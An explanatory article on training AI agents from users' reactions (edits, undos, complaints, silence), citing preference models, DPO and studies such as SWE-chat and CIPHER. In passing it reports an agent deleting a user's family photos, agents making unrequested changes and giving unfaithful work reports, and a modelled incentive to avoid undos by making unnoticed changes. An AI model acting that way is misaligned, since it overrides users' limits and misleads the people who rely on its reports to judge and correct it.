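# Training AI agents on users' edits, undos and complaints

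## What it means to learn from a user's reaction

AI agents can be trained on how users react to their work. After an agent does a task, the user may edit the result, undo it, complain about it or leave it as it is. Developers record these reactions and adjust the agent so that users object less to its later work. The method descends from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which hired annotators compare examples of machine behaviour and an algorithm infers from their choices what people want. Here, the feedback comes instead from a user who needed the work done and has seen the actual result.

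### Agents, policies and rewards

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an AI agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages to other agents. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) adopts an older, broader definition from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook, in which an agent is anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors, including a thermostat. The agents discussed here are mostly language models that can open files, edit code or click buttons on a person's behalf.

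Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number, and shifts towards actions that got higher numbers. A *state* is the situation the agent is in, and an *action* is what it does there. A *policy* is the agent's rule of behaviour, which gives the probability of each action in each state. A *reward function* is a rule that gives each step the agent takes a number for how good that step is for the person. A *segment* is a stretch of states and actions that a person judges. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022), every segment has one more state than it has actions, because it includes both the state before the first action and the state after the last one. The final state matters because a person may care a good deal about where a segment leaves things.

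In a board game, the designer can write down the reward function, such as one for a win and zero for a loss. Most of what people want from an assistant is hard to specify this way. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. A designer could try to write a formula over the robot's sensor readings, but the robot would often maximise the formula without satisfying the person. Demonstrating the task doesn't solve the problem when the robot has many joints and a body very unlike a human one. People can still recognise when the task is done well, and the paper's method relies on that.

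### From comparisons to a trained model

The method of Christiano and colleagues keeps two neural networks, one for the policy and one for an estimate of the person's reward function. Three processes run side by side:

1. The policy acts in its environment, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to collect as much estimated reward as possible.
2. The system picks pairs of segments from the resulting behaviour and shows them to a person as short video clips.
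3. A second algorithm adjusts the reward estimate until it fits the person's choices so far.

The clips lasted one or two seconds, and contractors took three to five seconds to judge an average pair. They could prefer one clip, call the two equally good, or decline to compare them. The system dropped the pairs they declined to compare and stored the rest in a database with the contractors' judgements. Each recorded judgement is a *label*, meaning that a learning algorithm treats it as evidence of what people want. Most of the simulated robotics tasks and Atari games that Christiano and colleagues tried took between fifteen minutes and five hours of human time. About an hour was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a task for which nobody had a reward formula.

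The step from choices to numbers needs an assumption about how people choose, because people are inconsistent and a comparison by itself contains no quantities. The usual assumption is the logistic choice rule. Let *a* be the sum of the estimated rewards in clip A and *b* the sum in clip B. The rule then gives the chance that the person prefers A:

P(A over B) = e^a / (e^a + e^b) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

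Suppose the current estimate gives the three steps of clip A rewards of 1, 0 and 1, and those of clip B rewards of 0, 1 and 0. The sums are 2 and 1, so the rule predicts that the person will choose A about 73% of the time. The penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability predicted for the clip the person chooses, which is about 0.31 for A and 1.31 for B. Training adjusts the estimate to make the total penalty over all labels as small as possible, so a surprising choice changes the estimate more than an expected one.

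The prediction depends only on the gap between the two sums. Totals of 102 and 101 would yield the same 73%, so comparisons alone can't determine the absolute level of reward. Equal totals give 50%, and a gap of three gives about 95%. Elo ratings in chess work the same way, using the difference between two players' ratings to estimate the chance that one beats the other. To account for carelessness, Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10% chance that the rater answers at random. In the example, this lowers the prediction from 73% to about 71%, and it keeps the prediction from exceeding 95% however large the gap.

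Developers of language models adopted the scheme, asking annotators to choose between two written responses. They kept the logistic rule and a less visible assumption, that a person's choice depends only on the sum of the rewards within each segment. This is an example of a *preference model*, an assumption about how a person's reward function produces their labels. According to *SP3O* (2026), most work in the field still relies on the summed-reward assumption, although Knox and colleagues challenged it in 2022.

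### Before, during and after the action

A user can steer an agent at three moments. Before the agent acts, the user gives instructions and may have to approve individual steps. While it acts, the user can interrupt. Once it has finished, the user can respond to the result. Anything the user does or says at that point that could serve as training data is an *after-the-fact signal*, whether it is an edit, an undo, a complaint, or silence.

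Instructions are easy to give but usually incomplete. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) points out that users are not prompt engineers, and that they may leave preferences out of a request or not know they have them. Approvals are limited in a different way, because a person approving a proposed step has to imagine its result. People also tire of approving steps, or come to trust the agent enough to skip doing so. Anthropic found that newer users of Claude Code, its coding agent, let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and that the share passes 40% by their 750th session. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic reads this as a shift from checking every step to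 stepping in when something looks wrong.

Users interrupt agents while watching unfinished work, and they do so for different reasons. By Anthropic's count, 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, while 17% came because the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much. In another 7%, the user had already received enough help to carry on alone. An algorithm that treated every interruption as a judgment of quality would be wrong fairly often.

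Programmers, at least, respond to finished work far more often than they interrupt it. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their exchanges with coding agents. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns, and in 45.7% they pushed back after it had finished, by correcting it, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. The agents stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3%. These developers are early adopters and a language model classified the turns, so the exact figures may not carry over to other users. But the tenfold difference between pushback and interruptions would probably remain even if many turns were misclassified. Changes to the agents' code are another signal. Of the code they wrote, 59.4% survived into the versions that users committed; either the agent rewrote the rest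 or the user overwrote or deleted it.

User reactions appeal to developers first because they supply more data than any annotation budget could buy. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe a code-completion model that handles over 400 million requests a day, giving the company Cursor extensive data on which suggestions programmers accept or reject. GitHub, whose Copilot assistant competes with Cursor's products, now trains on suggestions that individual subscribers accept or modify, unless they opt out. The Decoder's *GitHub will use Copilot interaction data to train AI models* gives the start date as April 24, 2026. GitHub reports that training on data from Microsoft employees had already raised acceptance rates.

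A user who rewrites an agent's email is about to send it, so they have a stake in the result that a contractor judging a two-second clip of a backflip does not. Misra and colleagues argue that edits should be of reasonable quality because the user has this stake and nobody has to pay for the effort. The argument is plausible, but they assume it rather than test it, since their experiments used simulated users.

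Developers usually train coding agents in simulated environments, but *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, says that the user is much harder to simulate than the computer. To avoid this source of error, Cursor turns real users' responses to its Composer agent into rewards, and it can release a retrained version as often as every five hours. In a live comparison, the agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. These gains are modest, and the company reported them itself. Both figures measure users' reactions, so they show that users objected less, which is good evidence, though not proof, that the code was better.

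Jackson, Trapani and colleagues expect this feedback to become less frequent but crisper as agents take on longer jobs, because a user who returns after several hours will respond to a complete outcome instead of a single edit. It may be crisper in the sense that the user can see whether the whole thing works. But each response also covers many decisions, and someone has to work out which of them the user minded.

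### An illustration: twelve files

Suppose a user asks an agent to tidy a project folder. The agent correctly predicts every detail of how the folder will look afterwards, then moves 12 files to an archive. After seeing the result, the user restores three of the files, renames another, and writes that the agent should have left the drafts alone. The user had not mentioned drafts in the request or at any time before it.

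The job in the illustration is an ordinary one. Anthropic offers its Claude Cowork agent for renaming and sorting folders of drafts, downloads and attachments, and Anthropic's *Organize files across your desktop* invites users to walk away and come back to a tidy desktop with a summary of what went where. Such jobs can go wrong in a simpler way, when the agent is mistaken about the facts. Futurism reported that Nick Davidov, a developer, says he asked Cowork to organise his wife's desktop and it wiped out nearly two decades of family photographs. By the agent's own account, its script had deleted what it took for a separate, empty folder. A better forecast would have prevented that loss. In the illustration, the agent knew exactly where every file would end up but did not know that the user would mind.

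In reinforcement learning terms, the state is the layout of the folder, each file move is an action, and the twelve moves together form a segment. The user's response can be turned into a label, but the user was never asked to choose between two clips. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, supply the missing comparison by treating almost any human behaviour as a choice from a set of options, often an unspoken one, in which a person is exponentially more likely to pick an option the higher its reward. With two options, this is the logistic rule again. When someone improves a robot's path, for instance, the options are the original path and the improved one, and the person has chosen the improved one. On that reading, the user has chosen the repaired folder over the one the agent produced.

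Jeon and colleagues also warn that the learner may guess an unspoken set of options wrongly, because nobody observes it. The user may have restored three files because only those three were worth the trouble of retrieving. The eight left in the archive may be there because the user approves, or because the user never scrolled down. The written complaint seems to compare the agent's result with leaving the drafts where they were, an outcome that appears in neither folder.

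The user could have been reacting to the outcome, because the files were no longer where they expected them, or equally to the agent's decision to move drafts based on the word "tidy". Formal models divide along similar lines. Partial return adds up the rewards collected within a segment, while regret measures how far the agent's decisions in that segment fall short of the best available ones. If the agent fits its reward estimate with the wrong model, it will learn something from the three restored files that the user did not mean.

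The other difficulty is knowing when the preference formed. The user may have wanted the drafts left alone for years but never had a reason to say so. Or the user may have formed the preference only on seeing the archive, which would make it a constructed preference. *AcCoRD* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work with users, includes preferences that form only when the agent brings up the relevant information. The complaint would read the same in both cases and get the same label in a training set. It is therefore unclear whether the user would object again if the agent tidied a similar folder the same way next month.

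## What an edit, an undo, a complaint and silence each show

A user who reacts to an agent's finished work has seen only one result, so the alternative to compare it with has to come from the reaction. Edits, undos, complaints and silence differ in how much of that alternative they provide.

### What each signal compares

An *edit* is a user's change to the agent's output that keeps part of it. The user prefers the edited version to the original by enough to justify the work of editing. The edited version may still not be ideal, because people stop editing once further improvement isn't worth the effort. If the user could just as easily have discarded the agent's work, the edit also suggests that they preferred the edited version to having nothing from the agent.

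An *undo* restores, in whole or in part, the state before the agent acted. It shows that the user prefers the earlier state to the new one. Both states existed, so a developer can record them exactly, but the comparison is coarse. If an agent makes ten useful changes and one intolerable one, a full undo counts against all eleven. Partial undos are more precise, but the line between them and edits is blurry. In the folder example, the user who took three of the twelve files back out of the archive undid three moves, which could equally be called editing the folder.

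A *complaint* is a message in which the user says that the result is unwanted, with or without a reason. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) uses three grades of complaint in its experiments. In the first, the user explains how to fix the answer; in the second, the user only points out the problem; and in the third, the user only says that the answer is wrong. A developer can build an alternative answer from the first, but the other two provide no preferred answer to compare with the rejected one. Real complaints are often like these last two. One programmer quoted in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) reran the build with a new checkpoint and found it "broken still". That is useful evidence about the fault, but the working program that the programmer would prefer has not been written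 yet.

*Silence* means that the user makes no edit, undo or complaint while the developer is logging. A silent user has not ranked one result above another. Silence also depends on how long the log runs, since a user who first opens the archive a month later will count as silent in a log that closes after a week.

### The signals in programmers' records

The SWE-chat dataset shows these signals in practice. It comes from developers who installed Entire.io, an open-source tool that saves transcripts of their sessions with coding agents to a separate branch of the project. The tool links each transcript to a commit (a saved version of the code) and records which lines a human wrote and which the agent wrote. Baumann and colleagues search GitHub for public projects that use the tool and download the saved data, so they can compare what users said about the agent's work with what they did to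 it.

The September 2026 version covers 589 users and 707 projects. About 69% of the sessions used Claude Code. The users are early adopters who opted in and work on public code, and about 16% of the sessions come from Entire.io's own project.

Of all the code agents wrote, including lines they later replaced themselves, 59.4% reached users' commits. Of the lines that remained when the agent had finished, users kept 65.4%. The second figure is the better measure of users' reactions, although Baumann and colleagues note that agents typically rewrite their own lines because a user has pushed back. Users deleted 29.8% of all the lines agents wrote, and agents overwrote 8.1% themselves. By subtraction, users overwrote less than 3% by hand, so programmers in this dataset seldom rewrite the agent's lines and instead delete them or tell the agent to try again.

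These percentages come from the 47.7% of sessions where the researchers could match lines to commits unambiguously, and they exclude sessions where the human wrote all the code. Deleted lines could also have survived in another form, such as in a different file, so the researchers checked 100 deletions by hand. In 92 of them, the code was completely gone.

Users push back after about 46% of prompts, and Baumann and colleagues divide this pushback into three kinds. In a *correction*, the user supplies missing context, clears up a misunderstanding or changes the request. In a *rejection*, the user refuses or reverts the work without saying what would be better. In a *failure report*, the user says the work doesn't run or behaves incorrectly. A correction usually contains at least a sketch of the alternative, while rejections and failure reports usually don't. Interruptions are a separate category,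 and come too early to count as after-the-fact signals. Counting interruptions, users objected in 50.2% of turns. Both rates cover only Claude Code sessions.

A small language model, Qwen3.5-9B, assigned the pushback labels. Two human annotators agreed with each other on 89% of a test sample, but the model matched their final labels only 67% of the time. Its agreement with them rose to 79% when the only distinction was between pushback and everything else. The overall pushback rate could easily be off by several percentage points, and the division into three kinds is even less reliable.

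### Edits that are not corrections

Users often change an agent's work because they have moved on to the next job. Suppose an agent drafts a letter and the user adds a paragraph because the client has just phoned. The new letter is better, so ranking it above the old one is correct, but the agent did nothing wrong. Counting how many of the agent's lines survive handles simple additions like this, because the agent's lines stay in place. It fails when a programmer reworks a sound function to support the next feature, because the agent's lines disappear just as they would if they had been faulty.

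Messages raise the same problem, and researchers differ on which ones count as complaints. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), which simulates users of coding agents from recorded sessions, defines pushback as a reaction against the agent's work or claims. This includes any question that casts doubt on one of the agent's choices, even a polite one. It excludes a next step given after the agent has finished what was asked, and information that the agent could not have had. Baumann and colleagues, by contrast, count missing context and changed requirements as corrections. A message saying that the client has switched to a different database since yesterday could therefore be a correction in their dataset but ordinary conversation in *SWE-WhatIf*. The narrower definition seems better for training, because an agent penalised for not knowing about the switch can learn nothing from the penalty except perhaps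 to guess.

An edit can also be a mistake. Tan, Meng and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Benchmarking Coding Agents When Users Touch the Code*, using a framework called SWE-Touch. They took coding tasks with automated tests and had a language model write small, plausible changes that conflict with the task. They kept only changes that made the tests fail even when combined with a known correct solution. When an agent reached the relevant code, the framework inserted the change with a message presenting it as the user's own work.

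On 200 tasks, these edits lowered the average success rate of nine models by 7.7 percentage points. GPT 5.5 lost 1.3 points, while Qwen3-Coder-480B lost 16.5. In a control with seven of the models, harmless edits changed the average by only 0.1 points, so interruption by itself did not cause the drop. Tan and colleagues also found that, in 63.3% of the failures on tasks the models had solved without user edits, the agent finished with the user's conflicting code still in effect.

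The SWE-Touch edits arrive mid-task, but a user can make the same mistake after the agent has finished. That user sincerely ranks the changed version higher but is wrong by their own standard, because they wanted the program to work. The edits were synthetic, so the experiment can't show how often real programmers make this mistake. They do have the opportunity, since users changed the code themselves in 59.0% of SWE-chat sessions, by Tan and colleagues' count. A training method that scored every edit as an improvement would encourage the deference behind most of these failures.

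### Undos and complaints with another target

People also undo changes to compare versions. A user might undo an agent's new page layout to see the old one again, then press redo and keep the new one. The log would contain an undo even though the user preferred the agent's version. A developer can catch this case by checking which version the user kept.

An undo is harder to interpret when the user returns to the earlier state only to start again. Baumann and colleagues give a real example, in which a user reverts work that the agent has already committed and asks for a completely different approach. The user still wants the feature, but the old code is a better starting point for it than the agent's attempt. If the developer records the undo as a plain preference for the earlier state, the agent learns that it should have done nothing, and if it learns this well, it will attempt less.

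A complaint can reflect a detail missing from the request rather than a mistake in the response. Don-Yehiya and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe, gets one, and then says it should be vegan. The complaint accurately states what the user wants, but the agent couldn't have known it from the request. To separate such cases, the researchers asked a language model whether each real complaint would apply to every future user with the same question. The model judged that 47.9% would, and a human reviewer agreed with 86% of a sample of its judgments. The remaining complaints may still help an agent serve the users who made them, but training a shared model on them would teach it to apply individual users' preferences to everyone.

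But poorly written requests don't seem to explain most complaints. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) compared the quality of requests that drew complaints with that of randomly chosen requests. The requests that drew complaints scored slightly worse in LMSYS, a collection of chats from a site where people test models against each other. WildChat, where people used ChatGPT for their own tasks, showed no such difference. WildChat is closer to ordinary use, so its result should probably count for more.

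Users also change their minds. Baumann and colleagues label a user a "mind changer" if they shift the overall goal partway through a session. One such user first asked the agent to hide a command, then to remove it entirely. If that user had objected to the hidden command, they would have been objecting to their own first instruction. Mind changers account for 4.6% of sessions of "vibe coding", in which the agent writes more than 99% of the committed code, and 8.0% of sessions in other modes. The difference is hard to interpret because a language model also assigned these labels, matching the human ones in 69% of test sessions, and because people who read less of the code may have fewer occasions to reconsider.

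Still, complaints contain information that a model can't easily find on its own. Don-Yehiya and colleagues asked models to improve answers that had drawn real complaints, with and without showing them the complaint. The larger model fixed the problem in 70% of cases without the complaint and 89% with it. The smaller model fixed it in 26% of cases without the complaint and 53% with it. Another model judged whether the problem was fixed, and its judgments on these real conversations agreed only weakly with a human's, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

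Developers who search only for annoyed users will miss some complaints. The counts in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* imply that 139 of users' 188 first challenges to an agent's report were labeled as dissatisfied, while the other quarter objected without sounding unhappy.

### An illustration: when undoing is worth the trouble

Even a user who dislikes a change may leave it alone if reversing it is a nuisance. A simple model, with invented numbers, shows what this does to the data. Let *L* be the user's loss, meaning how much worse the new state is for them than the earlier one. It is negative if the change is welcome. Let *c* be the cost of undoing, including the time it takes and the risk of breaking something else. The user tends to undo when *L* exceeds *c*, with some randomness:

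P(undo) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(L − c)))

This is the logistic rule again, with *L* − *c* in place of the gap between two clips. When the loss equals the effort of undoing, the user undoes the change half the time. The table gives the results for three changes when undoing takes a fair amount of effort (*c* = 3), when it takes the same effort but users notice only half of the changes, and when it takes little effort (*c* = 1).

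| Change | Loss *L* | Undone, *c* = 3 | Undone, *c* = 3, half noticed | Undone, *c* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welcome | −2 | 0.7% | 0.3% | 5% |
| Minor nuisance | 1 | 12% | 6% | 50% |
| Serious harm | 5 | 88% | 44% | 98% |

An undo is much stronger evidence than silence. Suppose an agent makes equal numbers of welcome changes and minor nuisances, and undoing a change takes 3 units of effort. If the user undoes a change, there is a 95% chance it was a nuisance. If the user does nothing, the chance that the change was welcome rises only from 50% to 53%, because users leave most minor nuisances alone.

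Silence is better evidence that nothing terrible has happened, provided people are looking. If welcome changes and serious harms are equally common, silence raises the chance that a change was welcome to 89% when users notice every change, but only to 64% when they notice half. Undos remain equally strong evidence when users notice half the changes, because the number of undos halves for good and bad changes alike. In this model, an agent could therefore reduce its undos as effectively by making changes that people overlook as by making better ones.

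An easier undo button increases the number of undos and changes the mix of problems they reflect. Suppose an agent makes 100 changes, of which 90 are minor nuisances and 10 are serious harms, and users notice all of them. If undoing takes 3 units of effort, users undo about 20 changes, and 45% of those undos concern serious harms. If it takes 1 unit, they undo about 55, and only 18% concern serious harms. The agent behaves identically in both cases, but a developer comparing the month before the new button with the month after would find that the undo rate had nearly tripled and might conclude that the agent had got worse. Undo rates alone reflect only *L* − *c*, so the developer also has to know the effort of undoing, *c*, to learn how much users minded.

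How hard it is to undo a change also affects which jobs people give to an agent. In interviews for *ECHO* (2026), a system for editing presentations with AI, participants said they kept AI to early drafts and low-stakes edits because they could not reliably recover from a bad change. An ordinary undo command might leave the document half rewritten. They said a dependable undo would make them more willing to let AI work on nearly finished documents. If they did as they said, a better undo button would bring in undos from more valuable work, where losses are larger, as well as more undos of minor changes. The illustration above leaves out this shift towards more valuable work because it holds the mix of jobs fixed.

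Correcting an agent can also take more work as the agent does more. *Habermolt* (2026) describes a platform on which AI representatives take part in deliberations for their users. Users can revise what a representative has contributed, but most never do. When they correct the representative's picture of their views, the correction applies only to future contributions, so they have to find and fix each old one by hand. The evidence is slight, with 48 actions by 13 users over 22 days, some of them prompted by a reminder email, but it is still a good reason not to treat unrevised contributions as endorsed.

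### How much goes unremarked

*Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) is the largest attempt to count the problems that users say nothing about. It uses 100,000 English-language conversations from WildChat, whose users got free access to ChatGPT in exchange for letting researchers publish the transcripts. Language models tagged each conversation for signs of trouble, and a language model then used the tags to decide whether the conversation had failed. A failure was *visible* if the user noticed and reacted to it, and *invisible* if the user did not. Conversations with both kinds were labeled *mixed*.

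By this count, 63% of the conversations involved a failure. Of the failures, 79% were invisible, 12% visible and 9% mixed. In one common type, the AI gives a plausible answer to a question the user didn't ask, and neither side mentions it. In another, it gives a wrong answer with complete confidence and the user accepts it. The most common type is the "walkaway", in which the user stops replying before the problem is solved.

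The 79% probably overstates how often people let a failure pass, because in 63% of the conversations the user wrote only one message and so had little chance to show a reaction. Among conversations with more than one user message, 50% of failures were invisible. This is the fairer figure for users who stayed, and it is still too high to treat silence as success. Potts and Sudhof also gave 2,000 of the old requests to newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%, but most of the remaining failures were still invisible. The drop in the failure rate is informative, but the invisibility of the remaining failures is much less so, because all 2,000 conversations had a single user message and nobody was there to object to the new answers.

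These are also language models' judgements of what a user wanted. In 94% of cases, two models agreed on whether there was a failure, but they could both be wrong in the same way, and their judgements couldn't be checked with the user.

Developers make opposite assumptions about what it means when a user leaves. *TRACE* (2026), which includes a detector for dissatisfied users of conversational agents, lists an abrupt end to a session as an explicit sign of dissatisfaction, with the same full weight as a thumbs-down. It gives less weight to a user rephrasing the question. A system that rewards the agent whenever nobody objects would count the same silence as a success. Some users who leave abruptly have surely given up, but others leave because they have what they came for.

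Programmers' records have a similar gap. A user who abandons an agent's output altogether commits nothing, so SWE-chat has no record of the session. The most complete rejections are therefore the most likely to be missing. Baumann and colleagues calculate that if 20% of all sessions had gone unrecorded in this way and scored zero, average success would fall from 73.2 to 58.6 on their 100-point scale.

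Even the code that survives is doubtful evidence of approval. Users commit 65.0% of the agent's lines when vibe coding, against 55.9% when they and the agent write the code together. Baumann and colleagues note that the agent's work may be better in the first case, or the user may be checking it less. Their security scans make the second explanation plausible, since vibe-coded commits introduced 0.47 detectable vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.15 for jointly written ones. The tasks may differ between the two modes, but a developer who used survival as a reward would favour vibe-coded work, despite its roughly threefold higher rate of detectable vulnerabilities.

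What a user's silence shows also depends on how skilled they are with AI. *A paradox of AI fluency* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026), a second study of WildChat, sorted about 21,000 conversations by how skilfully the user worked with the AI. The most fluent users had failures in 64% of their conversations, and 59% of those failures were visible. For the least fluent, the figures were 24% and 12%. A conversation with one of the most fluent users was therefore about thirteen times as likely to contain a visible failure. Part of this gap comes from the definition of fluency, which included refining and questioning answers. Even so, fluent users supply far more objections per conversation, and an agent trained on objections will mostly learn what bothers them, although they are a small minority in the data.

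Developers can't simply rely on praise instead. Liu and colleagues found that praise was rare, and that some users gave it when a model went along with a harmful request.

A more promising approach is to use complaints to learn what faults look like, then search for those faults where nobody complained. Nanda, Maddila and colleagues (2026) did this at Meta in *Wink*. They read hundreds of coding sessions that engineers had marked with a "Dislike" button and grouped the problems into types, such as ignoring instructions or getting stuck in a loop. They then ran language-model classifiers over more than 42,000 ordinary sessions and found at least one of these problems in about 29%. In 6.6% of the sessions, the agent had made changes that nobody requested. This is also the fault in the folder example, if one thinks that "tidy" didn't cover drafts. The method can't find a kind of fault that no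 user has recognised, such as a security hole in code that runs well.

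## Ways of turning reactions into training data

Suppose a user asks an agent for a note to a client about an overdue report. The agent writes "Hi Sam, just a quick note to say the report will be late." The user changes this to "Dear Sam, the report will be late" and sends it. A developer can use the two texts as a demonstration, a comparison, a penalty or a clue to the user's taste, and each use relies on a different assumption about the edit. In the formulas below, *x* is the request and anything else the agent could see, *y* is the agent's text and *y′* is the user's version. The agent's policy π gives the probability π(y | x) of writing *y* in response to *x*.

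### Four uses of one edit

The simplest use is imitation. Training adjusts the policy to maximise the average, over all recorded edits, of

log π(y′ | x)

Imitation assumes that *y′* is what the agent should have written. If the user stopped editing once the text was good enough, the agent learns to write text that is only good enough. Imitation also needs a rule for texts that nobody changed. Misra and colleagues call these *empty edits* and set *y′* = *y*, so the agent imitates its own text, even when the user never read it.

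A developer can instead record only that the user prefers *y′* to *y*. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method from 2023, trains a policy on such pairs without fitting a separate reward function first. It compares the policy with a frozen reference policy, π_ref, which is usually the model as it stood before training. It minimises the average of

−log σ( β log [π(y′ | x) / π_ref(y′ | x)] − β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] )

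Here σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), and β is a positive number that the developer chooses. Each term of the form β log [π / π_ref] acts as a reward, so this is the logistic rule again, with two texts instead of two clips. Before training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. Suppose training makes the user's version e² times more likely and the agent's version e³ times less likely. The log ratios are then 2 and −3, and with β = 0.1 the loss falls to about 0.47. Log ratios of −1 and −6 would give the same loss, so DPO can reduce the loss while making the user's version less likely than before. An empty edit has no effect, because the two texts are identical and the difference is always zero.

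DPO assumes that *y′* is a better answer to *x* than *y*. Misra and colleagues express this as a condition that the better *y′* is than *y*, the more often users change *y* into *y′* rather than the reverse. Partial improvements satisfy this condition. An edit that draws on something outside *x*, such as a phone call from the client, may not satisfy it, and DPO would then push the agent towards mentioning calls it knows nothing about.

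The amount of editing can also serve as a cost, *c*. The usual measure is Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. Counted in words, the note to Sam has a distance of 7, for one substitution and six deletions. The developer fits a function *f* that predicts this cost, by minimising the average of

(f(x, y) − c)²

and then uses reinforcement learning to find a policy with a low predicted cost, usually with a penalty for straying far from π_ref. The assumption is that more editing means worse work. But if the report had in fact been on time, the user would only have needed to insert the word "not". That edit has a distance of 1 and corrects a false statement, while the edit with a distance of 7 only changes the tone. Silence has a cost of zero, so it counts as success.

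Finally, the developer can ask a language model what preference would explain the edit, and store the answer as a description *d*, such as "prefers formal greetings and no filler". The agent reads the description before it writes the next note, so it draws its text from π(y | x, d) instead of π(y | x), and the model doesn't change. This assumes that the edit came from a preference that will recur, and that the description has the right scope. The same edit could come from a user who likes short notes in general, one who likes formal notes to clients, or one who knows that Sam is touchy.

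### Imitation and comparison in simulation

Misra and colleagues compared imitation with DPO mathematically and then in simulation. They found that for imitation, one round of edits closes at least a fraction γ of the gap between the agent's behaviour and the ideal, where γ is the smallest probability that a user's edit produces the ideal text. If γ is 0.1, as much as 90% of the gap may remain, and an agent that imitates the edits perfectly can't close the rest however much data it gets. DPO avoids this limit, but it needs data that covers the kinds of text a new policy might write.

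In the simulations, Llama 3.1 8B wrote summaries and emails, and the larger Qwen 3 32B played a user with a hidden list of preferences. A *strong* user edited each text to satisfy the whole list, while a *weak* user applied only some of it each time. Each method was trained on one kind of user, then tested with a strong user on 200 new texts. The table gives the average edit distance divided by the length of the agent's text, so lower is better.

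| Method | Summaries, strong user's edits | Summaries, weak user's edits | Emails, strong user's edits | Emails, weak user's edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitation | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both losses added | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Choice among trained models | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

As the theory predicts, imitation improved summaries substantially when the edits came from a strong user but hardly at all when they came from a weak one. DPO did best on emails, but on summaries with a strong user it did worse than no training. Models trained with DPO, alone or in combination, also tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit, and the researchers cut off the repetition before scoring.

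The method in the last row keeps the separately trained models and picks one for each new text. It favours the model with the lowest average edit cost so far, with a bonus for models it has seldom tried. It never came first, but it was never more than about 0.08 behind the best method. Imitation was up to 0.57 behind and DPO up to 0.87. This seems the safest of the five methods for a developer who doesn't know how thoroughly users edit. Misra and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning on edit cost because they found it hard to implement.

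### PRELUDE and CIPHER

An earlier project used written descriptions. Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, proposed a framework called PRELUDE, in which an agent infers a description of the user's taste from past edits and uses it to keep future edits small. Their algorithm for doing this, CIPHER, handles each request as follows:

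1. It converts the new context into a list of numbers and finds the past contexts with the most similar numbers, either one or five of them.
2. If it has found several, a language model merges their stored descriptions into one.
3. The agent writes its text with that description in its prompt.
4. The user edits the text, and CIPHER measures the edit distance.
5. If the distance is below a threshold, CIPHER stores the description it has just used. Otherwise, it asks the language model what preference would explain the edit and stores the answer.

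Without the threshold, a language model would have to explain why a user changed nothing, and it would conclude that the user had no preferences even though the description had worked.

Gao and colleagues tested CIPHER on 200 rounds each of summarising documents and writing emails from notes. The user's hidden preferences depended on the document's source. For example, the user wanted news articles retold for young children and Wikipedia pages cut down to bullet points. The agent was not told the source and had to infer it from the text. GPT-4 simulated the user in two stages. It first checked whether the text already satisfied the preference, then edited the text only if it did not. Without the first stage, GPT-4 edited every text, even when there was nothing to fix.

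The table shows the total edit distance over 200 rounds, counted in tokens (words or pieces of words). Where the researchers tried several versions of a method, the table gives the best result for each task.

| Method | Summaries | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 48,269 | 31,103 |
| One description, fixed after early rounds | 65,218 | 24,562 |
| One description, revised every round | 57,915 | 26,852 |
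| Similar past edits as examples | 38,560 | 30,949 |
| Similar past edits, with a taste inferred from them | 40,747 | 24,292 |
| CIPHER | 32,974 | 8,391 |
| True taste supplied | 6,573 | 1,851 |

CIPHER reduced editing by about 32% for summaries and 73% for emails. Using a single description of the user's preferences for all documents produced worse summaries than no learning, probably because a style that suits one source can be badly wrong for another. CIPHER's summaries still needed five times as much editing as summaries written using the user's true preferences.

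The descriptions were less accurate than the reduction in editing might suggest. Gao and colleagues checked whether each description was closer to the true taste for its source than to the tastes for the other sources. For summaries, it was closer in 48% to 57% of rounds, depending on the version of CIPHER, compared with 20% for guessing. For emails, it was closer in 36% to 49% of rounds, compared with 25% for guessing, and the version with the least editing had the lowest accuracy. An agent can apparently save its user work with a partly wrong description. For example, by round 199, the description for film reviews was "Concise, Structured Q&A with Whimsical Clarity". The question-and-answer format was correct, but the whimsy was wrong and may have come from the descriptions for paper abstracts.

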